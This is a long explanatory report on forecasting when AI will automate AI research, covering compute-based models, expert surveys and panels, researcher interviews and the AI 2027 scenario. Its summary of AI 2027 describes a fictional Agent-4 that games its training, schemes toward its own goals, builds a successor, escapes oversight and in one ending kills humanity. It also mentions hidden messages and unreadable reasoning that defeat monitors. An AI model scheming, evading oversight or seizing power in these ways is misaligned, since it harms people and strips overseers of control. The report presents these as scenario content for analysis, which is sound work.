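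A threshold shows whether progress would accelerate but not when a milestone would arrive. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates the whole process to calculate those dates.

In its original version, the model starts from METR's trend in time horizons and a guess about the horizon that an automated coder would need. It converts that guess into a requirement for effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. It then moves forward in small steps:

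1. It takes the leading company's staff, experimental compute and training compute from a projection.
2. It calculates how much coding AI can do at its present level, and how good its research taste is.
3. It combines these with human labour and experimental compute to get the amount of research done.
4. That research raises software efficiency, by less as ideas become harder to find.
5. Higher efficiency and more training compute raise effective compute, which makes AI more capable in the next step.

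The date of a milestone is when AI reaches the required level. Because nobody knows the right parameter values, the project runs many simulations with values drawn at random from ranges its forecasters consider plausible. The forecast is the spread of dates across those simulations.

Coding matters most at first. Once AI can write all the code, the company runs short of computing power for experiments, and further gains in coding help less and less. Progress then depends mainly on research taste, since better choices get more out of each experiment. The project uses the term "taste-only singularity" for a case where improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of AI's research speed-up come faster than the last. With Lifland's median parameters in December 2025, each doubling took 20% longer than the last, but the doublings became faster in 38% of his simulations. The company would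 also be adding chips, so a takeoff could be quicker than these figures suggest.

The project acknowledges that only some parameter values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Daniel Kokotajlo, its executive director, wrote that he trusted the model less to predict how fast a takeoff would be than to predict when one would start. The forecasters also adjust the results by hand. In December, Lifland moved his median date for an automated coder from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and data shortages.

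### One parameter that moves the date by 21 years

One of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters can outweigh most of the others. It determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note by Thomas Kwa, found that changing this parameter could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

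The reason is that small differences compound. Suppose an automated coder needs 15 more doublings of the time horizon and the next one takes four months. If every doubling takes four months, the coder arrives in five years. If each takes 10% less time than the last, it arrives in two years and eight months. If each takes 10% more, it arrives in ten and a half years. The few years of data could fit any of these patterns.

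The required horizon is uncertain too. In December 2025, Kokotajlo did not know whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or 100 years would be needed. The difference is about ten doublings, or nearly three and a half years if each doubling takes four months.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal had criticised an earlier version of this approach in 2025. That version, set out in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), was the model behind the *AI 2027* scenario. One of titotal's main objections was that the model assumed doublings keep getting faster, which he thought had little support in theory or data. This assumption also made the result depend very little on how capable AI was at the start. In the illustration above, if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, any number of doublings takes at most 40 months. An AI that could work for only a few seconds would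 therefore reach the goal almost as soon as one that could work for hours.

The project accepted that the old model had serious faults but kept the possibility of accelerating doublings. It argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, at which point the time horizon becomes infinite, and that steady doublings can never make it infinite. Users of the new model can choose steady doublings instead. When Kokotajlo did so with his other parameters unchanged, the forecast arrival of the automated coder moved back five years, to 2034. Offering this option answers the complaint that the assumption was hidden, but the choice still rests more on theory than on data.

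The project also found equally important faults itself. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, efficiency would grow twice as fast for ever, even though ideas get harder to find. It also left out experimental compute, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would help before coding was fully automated. With Lifland's median parameters, the new model moved the forecast for the superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder, from January 2027 to December 2031. Lower estimates of how much early automation would help accounted for about two of those five years. Other parameter changes, slower growth in staff and chips, and adding experimental compute accounted for about one year each.

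### A model with eight parameters

Kwa built his own model partly to avoid depending on time horizons. It has eight parameters and two main equations. One gives the rate at which software efficiency *S* improves:

*S*′ = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1 − *β*)

Here *L* is human labour, *C* is computing power, and *f* is the share of AI research that AI can do. People concentrate on the remaining work, so automating half the tasks doubles the effect of their labour, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The exponents *α* and *ζ* determine how much labour and compute each contribute. The exponent *β* determines how fast ideas become harder to find, and equals 1/*r* if *r* measures the return to labour and compute combined.

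In the other equation, *f* rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The curve starts from Kwa's assumption that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the work in January 2026. It approaches 100% but never reaches it, so some work always remains for people. Kwa also assumed that abundant AI labour on one task cannot make up for a shortage of human labour on another, and that time horizons do not grow at an accelerating rate.

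Despite these cautious assumptions, the median simulation passes 99% automation around 2032. By 2035, research output in most simulations is between 300 and 3,000 times its starting level. The results depend mainly on *β* and on how much extra efficiency it takes to automate more tasks. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

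The agreement between a model with eight parameters and one with 33 offers limited reassurance, because the two could share the same mistakes. Kwa spent about 15 hours on his model and took many of his values from other forecasting models or from asking around. His range for *β*, from 0.3 to 1, corresponds to *r* between 1 and 3.3, which excludes the lower values that Epoch considers possible, as do Davidson and Houlden. No one can test the model on earlier years, because AI did too little of the research before 2025.

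METR's finding about Anthropic would put automation well ahead of Kwa's starting point. Even with the largest labour exponent in his range, 0.35, making progress 1.7 times as fast would take about 4.6 times as much effective labour, which means AI would already be doing 78% of the work. Smaller exponents would require an even higher share. If METR is right about the speed, automation may be much further along than Kwa assumed, labour may matter more than his range allows, or AI may have caused less of the speed-up than METR guessed.

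### From 2032 back to 2027

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts repeatedly since publishing the new model. The milestones differ between updates, so the dates in this table do not form a single series.

| Update | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 | Automated coder in mid-2032 | New model with weaker effects from early automation |
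| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount | Three months of new evidence |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher around the end of 2028 | Superhuman AI researcher around 2030 | Forecasts based on uplift and revenue as well as time horizons |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The AI Futures Project presented the April update as keeping the same basic approach. The August update addressed the weakness Kwa had identified. Lifland and colleagues wrote that it was unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They therefore gave most weight to coding uplift, for which they could set a clearer target.

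Their simplest version uses three numbers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently made coding twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings or 21 months, so the coder would arrive around May 2028. Starting from an uplift of 1.04, which he treated as a lower bound, would delay it by about two years. This two-year range is much narrower than 2028 to 2049, but the doubling time comes largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff.

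For revenue, they projected how a leading AI company's income would rise with capability and guessed what income would correspond to an automated coder. Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from uplift, revenue and time horizons, and took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence. But in the same update Lifland and colleagues conceded that they might have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views. They also began to simulate the training of new models explicitly, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in their model.

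In the August update, the forecasters also assumed for the first time that development goes as fast as technically feasible. They had not previously made clear whether they allowed for a government slowdown. Some of the change in their forecast dates could therefore come from the new assumption rather than from new evidence about AI.

Less than three months later, METR's report surprised all of them. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November 2026 was less than 4%. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

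They reached this view by comparing several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in research uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Steady growth in staff's reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

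These methods are not independent, because most use Anthropic's data and several rely on the same reports from its staff or the same assumptions about research taste. The earliest date also moves most when the forecasters add information. It moved later when they kept only simulations that also matched a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because the remaining simulations had been accelerating less sharply.

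A deeper problem is that the filtering treats METR's estimate as correct and looks for versions of the model that agree with it. When a model gives an observation less than a 4% chance, the observation may be wrong, or the model may be wrong in a way that no choice of parameters can fix. For example, a forecaster might give a 1.7-fold speed-up a 4% chance beforehand, and expect METR to report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. After the report, the chance that the speed-up was real would be only 25%.

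The forecasters had good reasons to start above 4%, since they never fully trusted the model and had other evidence of rapid progress. They looked for an explanation for the model's error but reached no strong conclusions. Until they find one, the February date deserves little weight, and the simpler extrapolations are a better guide to what METR's finding implies.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that the forecasters changed their forecasts too much. He attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to research compute, and he objects to the step from a superhuman AI researcher to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. People who expect that step to take a long time usually point to the difficulty of collecting data outside AI research. METR studied only AI research, so its findings give them no reason to change their minds. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, AI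 can likewise improve rapidly at optimising algorithms while its value to the wider economy grows much more slowly.

A variant of the November model shows how much this could matter. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) divides research taste into two skills: choosing ideas that still work when scaled up from small experiments to large models, and judging whether better test scores reflect real value. Companies can check the first quickly and train AI on the results, but the second is hard to measure and easy to game. In the main scenario, the first skill improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace and the second by only half a standard deviation, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives in February 2029. If both improve at the faster rate, it arrives in June 2027.

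Early evidence on research taste does not rule out the slower rate. Lifland and colleagues reported in August that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in preliminary results from P-Zero Research. But the tests used tasks with verifiable answers, where ronbodkin would expect AI to improve fastest.

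## Surveys, forecasting panels and interviews

People who build mathematical models of AI research have to guess many of the numbers, and most of the models leave out how governments and the public would respond. Surveys, forecasting panels and interviews gather judgments on both from a wider range of people, which researchers call elicitation.

### How elicitation works

The choice of respondents matters because knowing about AI and forecasting well are different skills. AI researchers know the technology but usually have no record as forecasters. Superforecasters, whose record is mostly on world affairs, may know little about AI. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) defined superforecasters as people who had finished in the top 2% of a US government forecasting tournament or had been highly accurate on a public forecasting site. Researchers can now ask AI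 systems too. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, these systems equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but did significantly worse on conditional ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

The forecast event also needs to be defined precisely enough that people can later agree whether it happened. This is easy for a benchmark score but hard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

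Researchers ask each respondent for several dates, such as the years by which the chance of an event reaches 25%, 50% and 75%, because a single date would not show how uncertain the respondent is. Alternatively, they name the years and ask how likely the event is to happen by each one.

Researchers have to combine the forecasters' answers, and the method they use can greatly change the result. Suppose five people put the chance of a disaster at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The median is 1%, but the mean is about 12%. METR warned that some averages in its pilot were fragile because participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude.

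Once the outcome is known, researchers can score the forecasts. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and lower is better. Honesty is the best strategy under this rule. If someone believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is

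*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 today, so researchers also ask about the next year or two and check those answers. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. (Language models did most of the drafting of that review, and people directed, checked and revised it.)

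### How wording moves the dates

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from the research group AI Impacts. In late 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. It asked some of them when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median answer was 2047. It asked others when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their median answer was 2116.

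Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Yet respondents expected machines to become able to do every occupation 69 years after they could do every task. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation of occupations also requires economic deployment, but the questionnaire told respondents in both cases to think about feasibility, not adoption. People may become more cautious when they picture surgeons and carpenters instead of abstract tasks.

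The same review reports that the two medians were 13 and 48 years earlier than in a 2022 survey. A year of new evidence therefore moved each median by less than the gap between them. Even with a single definition, different ways of framing the question can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years.

More recent surveys differ just as widely. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote gives a different definition, under which AI must beat the best human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

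Cybernews, a technology publication, polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. On that looser definition, 22% thought AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. Only 19% thought current methods were enough to reach AGI, so at least a few respondents must have believed that AGI already existed but that current methods might not produce it.

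Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has separate questions for weaker and stronger forms of AGI, and the stronger one includes a robotics test. Sarma and colleagues report that estimates on such questions have fallen from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025. The table gives the dates Metaculus listed on 26 July 2026, when each question had between 1,800 and 1,900 forecasters.

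| Source | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Median 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | Median 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
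| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a trained person | 47% say it exists or will within two years |

### What the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has answered new questions roughly every month since mid-2025. It includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, along with about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

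The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median around 2057. These overall figures are approximate because the medians may come from different people.

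With this wording, panellists were forecasting a future vote, so their answers mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about one another. This caused confusion over an earlier question, which described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would later choose each as the closest match. The institute first reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that a scenario's probability and its expected share of the vote can differ even for a perfect reasoner. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or 22.5%, more than double the panellist's own probability. The institute corrected its wording but maintained that the major findings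 stood, and defended asking questions that it could score.

Average forecasts also hide a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even if we knew which expert to trust, much of the uncertainty would remain.

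The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey, run from 19 May to 10 June 2026, that asked a panel what a rapid transition would bring. In the survey's rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, while in its slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant.

| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
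|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| The same, by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

These differences may partly or wholly reflect other features of a world with rapid progress, such as weaker regulation or fiercer competition between countries, either of which could raise the risk by itself. But panellists' written explanations support the view that faster progress itself raises the risk, since optimists and pessimists agreed that it leaves society less time to adapt.

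Experts expected large but not unprecedented economic changes, far smaller than an intelligence explosion might suggest. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that in a rapid scenario they expected annual US growth of around 4%, compared with 2.5% in their overall forecast. They also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the fall.

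The panel also forecast one change in control arrangements. The median expert put the chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds at 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. The precise definition made the forecast possible to score, but it excluded a similar government action.

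### METR's pilot on faster research

In a pilot published in August 2025, METR asked 8 AI forecasting specialists and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to speed up threefold, and what would follow if it did. A threefold speedup meant that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

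The specialists gave a threefold acceleration a median chance of 20%, and the superforecasters gave it 8%. When METR asked both groups to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the specialists' median hardly changed, at 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose to 18%. Better-than-human scores on day-long research tasks would have given either group little new information, since many forecasters already expected them by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the specialists would consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would still be much more sceptical.

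METR later found that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier pace, but this does not settle the question. The latest two-year period that would count begins in January 2027. If progress started that period at twice the old rate and accelerated steadily, it would have to reach four times the old rate by the end to average three times the old rate. The comparison is loose because METR's finding uses a different measure and covers only one company.

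The two groups disagreed more about consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use in a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for every event, and the specialists' was above 18%. The gap remained when METR asked both groups to assume a tenfold acceleration. The specialists generally took faster progress to imply AGI, and expected AGI to transform energy use. The superforecasters were divided on whether faster progress implied AGI, and expected technical and physical barriers and human intervention to limit the damage. Evidence of faster AI research would therefore do little to resolve their disagreement about how it would affect society.

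### Interviews with 25 AI researchers

Interviews cover fewer people than surveys but show people's reasons for their views. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on 25 interviews from August and September 2025. Seven interviewees worked at leading AI companies, four used to, and nine were academics. The rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

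Seventeen interviewees described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up researchers who still supervise it closely, then handles parts of a project under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles. They disagreed about when this would happen and how quickly. Researchers at leading companies mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Eleven interviewees mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, which they often expected to be harder to automate.

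Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer about models that can do AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use and 20% expected public release. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, for a looser prediction that such systems would be "increasingly reserved" for companies or governments. Those who expected internal use pointed to competition and to the value of scarce computing power for a company's own research. Others said that companies need revenue to satisfy investors, or that governments would intervene.

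These expectations shaped interviewees' views on oversight. In 17 interviews, people worried that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it. Interviewees disagreed about red lines, which are limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments when AI crosses them. A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Supporters and critics recognised the same difficulties. Precise thresholds, such as benchmark scores, may not track the actual danger, and vague ones, such as "autonomous self-improvement", are hard to measure. Verifying compliance could require intrusive surveillance. A limit that takes effect too early could block useful work, and one that takes effect too late would be useless.

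Almost all interviewees favoured some form of transparency, including mandatory reports on how far companies have automated AI research and more visibility into internal deployment. Only five clearly said they preferred transparency to fixed limits, though often unprompted. They argued that nobody yet knows which thresholds will matter. But a government that learns of a danger still needs some way to act on it.

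The interviews are a good record of the arguments, but the counts cannot show how common each view is among AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of whom they found through contacts and recommendations. A single author grouped the answers into themes, and the AI model Claude classified each person's position for the charts.

### Forecasts compared with outcomes

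When the spring panel survey opened, the best 80% time horizon that METR had measured was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that the best would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, while the median superforecaster predicted 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. Naam's figure of four hours for the same model would already exceed all three medians. The experts' forecast implied a doubling about every seven months, which was METR's original trend. A doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours.

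The panel's longer-range forecast implies even slower progress. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would reach an eight-hour horizon at 80% success by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about 1.2 doublings, so the two medians imply a slowdown to one doubling every two and a half to three years. Superforecasters gave 2028 and the public 2037. METR's November results suggest that all three dates may be far too late. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is about 40 hours, and the ratio between its two horizons is the same as for Claude Mythos Preview, its 80% horizon is already close to eight hours. That estimate would be lower if Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was above the 16 hours that METR could confirm.

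Experts also underestimated progress on a benchmark of difficult programming problems. In a survey from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. However, the benchmark had only 15 problems, so the experts' error amounted to a few problems. GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, though no single model had solved all three. In an earlier study, the institute had also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

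One of Field and colleagues' interviewees, a researcher at a leading company, thought reaching a 40-hour horizon might take another five doublings, at four months each. That would put it around spring 2027, but GPT-6 Astra appears to have reached it earlier, in September 2026.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. Progress was rapid throughout the period, so the comparison favours people who tend to predict rapid change, even if they cannot tell when acceleration will stop. The *AI 2027* scenario, written by forecasters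 outside the companies, also overestimated progress in 2025.

### Slow updating, self-selection and interested respondents

Repeated errors in one direction suggest that forecasters respond too slowly to evidence. Someone who expects to predict an earlier date next year has reason to predict it now. Yet answers changed little when the same 264 experts and superforecasters answered the panel's question about AI's impact by 2040 in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. On a ten-point scale of technological importance, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Faster progress on benchmarks need not change a forecast of social impact much, however, if the respondent expects slow adoption to limit that impact.

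The same criticism applies to people who follow AI closely, such as the AI Futures Project's forecasters, who moved their dates sharply after METR's November report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz argues that they should have moved months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were progressing. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 six weeks before METR's report. The forecasters can reasonably reply that the companies benefit from looking fast, that METR is a separate organisation, and that the scores of public models alone were consistent with a single jump. Mowshowitz also worries that some people are now overreacting and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

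Self-selection is another problem, because people who think AI is especially important are more likely to study it and answer questions about it. Mother Jones describes the most alarmed forecasters as a small world. For example, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, have both warned of imminent danger and are married to each other. Agreement among people who share evidence and ideas is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. But concern about rapid progress extends beyond this group. In the Cybernews poll, 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Playtech reports that almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more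 than half wanted to slow or stop it, a figure that may come from the same poll.

Company researchers have a financial interest in optimism, and people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join AI companies. But these researchers also see unreleased models. Field and colleagues' interviewees described an academic culture that rewards criticism, where talk of an intelligence explosion can damage a reputation. Discounting only the company researchers' views would therefore introduce a different bias. Comparing forecasts on near-term questions with clear outcomes is a fairer way to judge accuracy, and Todd's evidence suggests that company leaders have recently done better than superforecasters on such questions.

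All of these surveys took place before METR's report of 5 November. The revisions since then have come from individuals, many of them in the circle that Mother Jones describes, so it is not yet clear whether views in the wider field have changed.

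## Written scenarios and how they have fared

A scenario is a dated account of how events might unfold, in which each event has to be possible given everything that has happened before it. Its writer therefore has to consider how developments combine. Forecasting panels usually ask about one thing at a time, so a panellist can expect rapid progress in AI, poor security at AI companies and a slow response from government without considering what happens if all three are true at once.

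Writing a scenario can expose assumptions that are easy to miss in separate forecasts. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, contains a small example, in which the leading AI company has agreed to share its models with Britain's AI institute before deployment. But only release to outsiders counts as deployment under the agreement, and the company keeps its best model for its own research, so the institute never sees it. Neither a forecast of capabilities nor a list of safety agreements would have revealed that gap.

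### Single stories, contrasting futures and games

*AI 2027* follows one course of events in detail, then splits into two endings. The team based its dates on the single year they considered most likely, which can differ from the median, the year by which they thought the chance had reached 50%. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 15% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing. By publication the team's medians were somewhat later, and in November 2025 they added a note to the scenario because so many readers had taken 2027 as their firm prediction.

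Some writers instead present several futures, chosen because they differ from one another, and usually give no probabilities. An official can then ask whether a policy would still make sense in each of them. This makes it harder to plan for only one future, though it can't show which one is coming.

In a tabletop exercise, people play company leaders, presidents or even AI systems, and a facilitator decides the results of their choices. Players often make moves that a lone writer would not have thought of. But they know that nothing real is at stake, and a few games are not enough to estimate how often a real government would make the same moves. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 such exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. It compares writing a scenario to the US military's practice of gaming out a war over Taiwan, which is worth doing even though nobody expects the real war to follow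 the game.

Scenarios also differ in whether they describe what the writers expect or what they want. The team presents *AI 2027* as a prediction, not a recommendation. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a later scenario the team published before the August update by Lifland and colleagues, describes the kind of international agreement the team would like to see.

### The story told in AI 2027

The scenario follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In mid-2025, the first AI agents that can use a computer go on sale as personal assistants. They are unreliable and few people use them, but more specialised agents begin to change programming and research. OpenBrain decides to concentrate on AI that speeds up AI research, to get ahead of its American competitors and China.

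From then on, the story tracks what the team calls the AI R&D progress multiplier. If it is 1.5, OpenBrain discovers as much in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier applies only to progress from better algorithms, which is about half of all progress in the scenario. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate.

| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best system | What it can do | Speed of algorithmic progress |
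|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Solves well-specified coding problems quickly, needs careful management | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost matches the top human research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better than any person, and much faster | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | Does most of the research | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Does AI research better than any person | 50 times |

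In the scenario, the Chinese government commits to the AI race in mid-2026. China has only about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, so the government merges the country's AI research under DeepCent and gathers new chips at one guarded site. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2. The American president retaliates with cyberattacks, which do no serious damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

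After the theft, the US government becomes more involved with OpenBrain. Soldiers and intelligence officers join the company's security team, and by May its contract with the Department of Defense requires security clearances for anyone who works on its models. By August, officials have plans to take other companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. They also have a plan for military strikes on Chinese data centres. China, now two months behind, is interested in an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats fail.

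Meanwhile, OpenBrain is losing the ability to check its own systems. People need several days to verify what Agent-3 does in one, so the company uses the weaker Agent-2 to help supervise it. Agent-4 is even harder to supervise. Its training rewarded results that looked good, and it ended up with different goals from OpenBrain's, which it is willing to scheme to achieve.

The story splits when evidence of this comes out and OpenBrain and the government must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, they keep using it, and Agent-4 builds a successor to serve its own goals. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and within a few years the AI systems no longer need people and kill them. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and returns to systems whose reasoning people can read. The government pools the computing power of other American companies to preserve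 the country's lead. Humanity survives, but a small committee ends up with enormous power.

### Which steps rest on models and which on judgement

For 2025 and 2026, the team mostly extrapolated straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. They warn that their forecasts after 2026 are much less certain, because AI's own contribution changes these trends from then on.

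The March 2027 date for the superhuman coder came from a model based on METR's time horizons. To date the later milestones, the team first estimated how long each step would take if only people worked on the software, then shortened that time to allow for help from AI. For instance, a step that would take people four years takes about five months if AI makes the work ten times as fast. In the story, the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher takes five months. The team thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times faster or slower than in the story, so events that fill a year there could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

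The theft, the president's decisions and China's response rest on the team's judgement, informed by the exercises and the experts they consulted, rather than on a model. The team calls its account of what Agent-4 wants "best-guess speculation".

The amount of detail a scenario gives about a step is a poor guide to how much evidence supports it. AI 2027 describes how thieves might copy Agent-2 in under two hours by taking about 4% of the model from each of about 25 servers. This description shows that such a theft is technically conceivable, but it includes no estimate of the chance that China would try it in February 2027 and succeed.

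The team identifies one technical assumption on which much of the story depends. In March 2027, OpenBrain's systems stop reasoning in written English and start passing themselves long lists of numbers that people cannot read. No leading company was known to do this when the scenario came out. The team suggests that other developments could have a similar effect, such as models learning to hide messages in harmless-looking text. But if the first AI systems to automate research still reasoned mostly in honest English, people would notice the systems' bad intentions much more easily, and the team says its story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

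### How the authors graded 2025

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the first year of the scenario with what had actually happened. For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast events were moving relative to the scenario, with 100% meaning on schedule. Their overall figure was about 65%. In July they said it was "more like 75%".

The overall figure depends on how one averages very different results:

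| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
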